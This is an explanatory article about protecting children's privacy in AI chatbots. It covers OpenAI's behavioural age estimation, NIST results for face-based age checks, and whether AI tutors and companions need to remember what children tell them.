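OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone is active, and how use changes over time. Children don't have to provide any new information, but the company has to analyse the habits of every user, including adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the software missed 12% of underage users. It also put their number at about 100 million a week, which would mean 12 million were missed. Those figures are months old, and OpenAI may have improved the software since.

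When the software mistakes adults for minors, it leads to more data collection. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, about 900 million of them adults. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of those adults, an invented figure, it would flag 45 million adults along with the 88 million minors it correctly identified, so about one flagged account in three would belong to an adult. Those adults can regain full access with a selfie, though some may have to submit an official document or a selfie video, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. Finding the children would therefore involve collecting many adults' faces, which would be held by a specialist supplier called Persona.

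Software that estimates age from a face has improved a lot. When NIST, the US standards institute, tested such software in 2014, the best was off by 4.3 years on average. NIST's current tests include Challenge 25, named after the shop practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. In 2024, the software that did best on this test passed 4.7% of underage people as 25 or over, Biometric Update reported at the time. In May 2026 the best result was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

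That test has a built-in margin of several years, which isn't available when checking whether someone has turned 13. In the 2024 results for ages 13 to 16, even the best software was off by about 2.5 years on average, enough to mistake a 12-year-old for a 14-year-old. Depending on the product, between 5.5% and 23.1% of under-13s got through. Yoti had the smallest average error for these ages in 2024 and again in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. A company could require a face to look 16 before treating the user as 13, but many real 13-year-olds would fail and have no document to prove their age.

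Companies can avoid part of this trade-off. Rules about sexual content or self-harm may have to depend on age, but keeping conversations only briefly and not training on them by default wouldn't harm adults. A company that applied those settings to everyone wouldn't need to identify which users were children to protect children's privacy.

### Does forgetting make a worse tutor or companion?

There is a serious argument for letting a system remember a child. Figueiredo spent seven weeks studying how 23 Brazilian children, parents and teachers used conversational systems. She recommends a separate profile for each child that keeps the context of earlier conversations and tracks progress. Without any record of earlier sessions, a tutor would have to identify again each day that a child makes mistakes when borrowing in subtraction. But Figueiredo didn't measure how much such profiles help. Her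 experiment used 1,200 simulated exchanges to test a way of structuring a tutor's questions.

A tutor also needs to remember very little. The note "forgets to borrow in three-digit subtraction" is enough to plan tomorrow's lesson, and it doesn't include Maya's name or anything about Leo. The maker could store the note on the device and delete the conversation it came from. Xiao and colleagues' toys kept a conversation going with only the 12 most recent messages and a running summary of earlier ones. A summary can hold far more than a lesson needs, so the maker would have to restrict what goes into it.

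The objection is stronger for a companion, because its purpose depends on knowing personal details. If Maya has told her fox that her grandfather died and the fox forgets, it may cheerfully ask what she is doing with her grandparents this weekend, and she would have to explain his death again. The experiment with PIPER offers only limited evidence here. Its younger children responded well to a robot that forgot, but they knew it for about an hour and told it nothing painful.

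Erasing conversations may also make a system worse at detecting danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute received ChatGPT's parental alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a service that erased each session might send even fewer. A company could keep a record that a worrying conversation took place without keeping what was said. But a list of flagged children is also sensitive, as the risk scores in Character.AI's archive show, so the company would need to delete it soon afterward.

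An AI companion could ask "Shall I remember that for next time?" and store only what the child agrees to. Deciding about one thing she has just said is much easier for a child than deciding about a memory feature in advance. But the question would interrupt the conversation, and a child who likes the companion may say yes every time.
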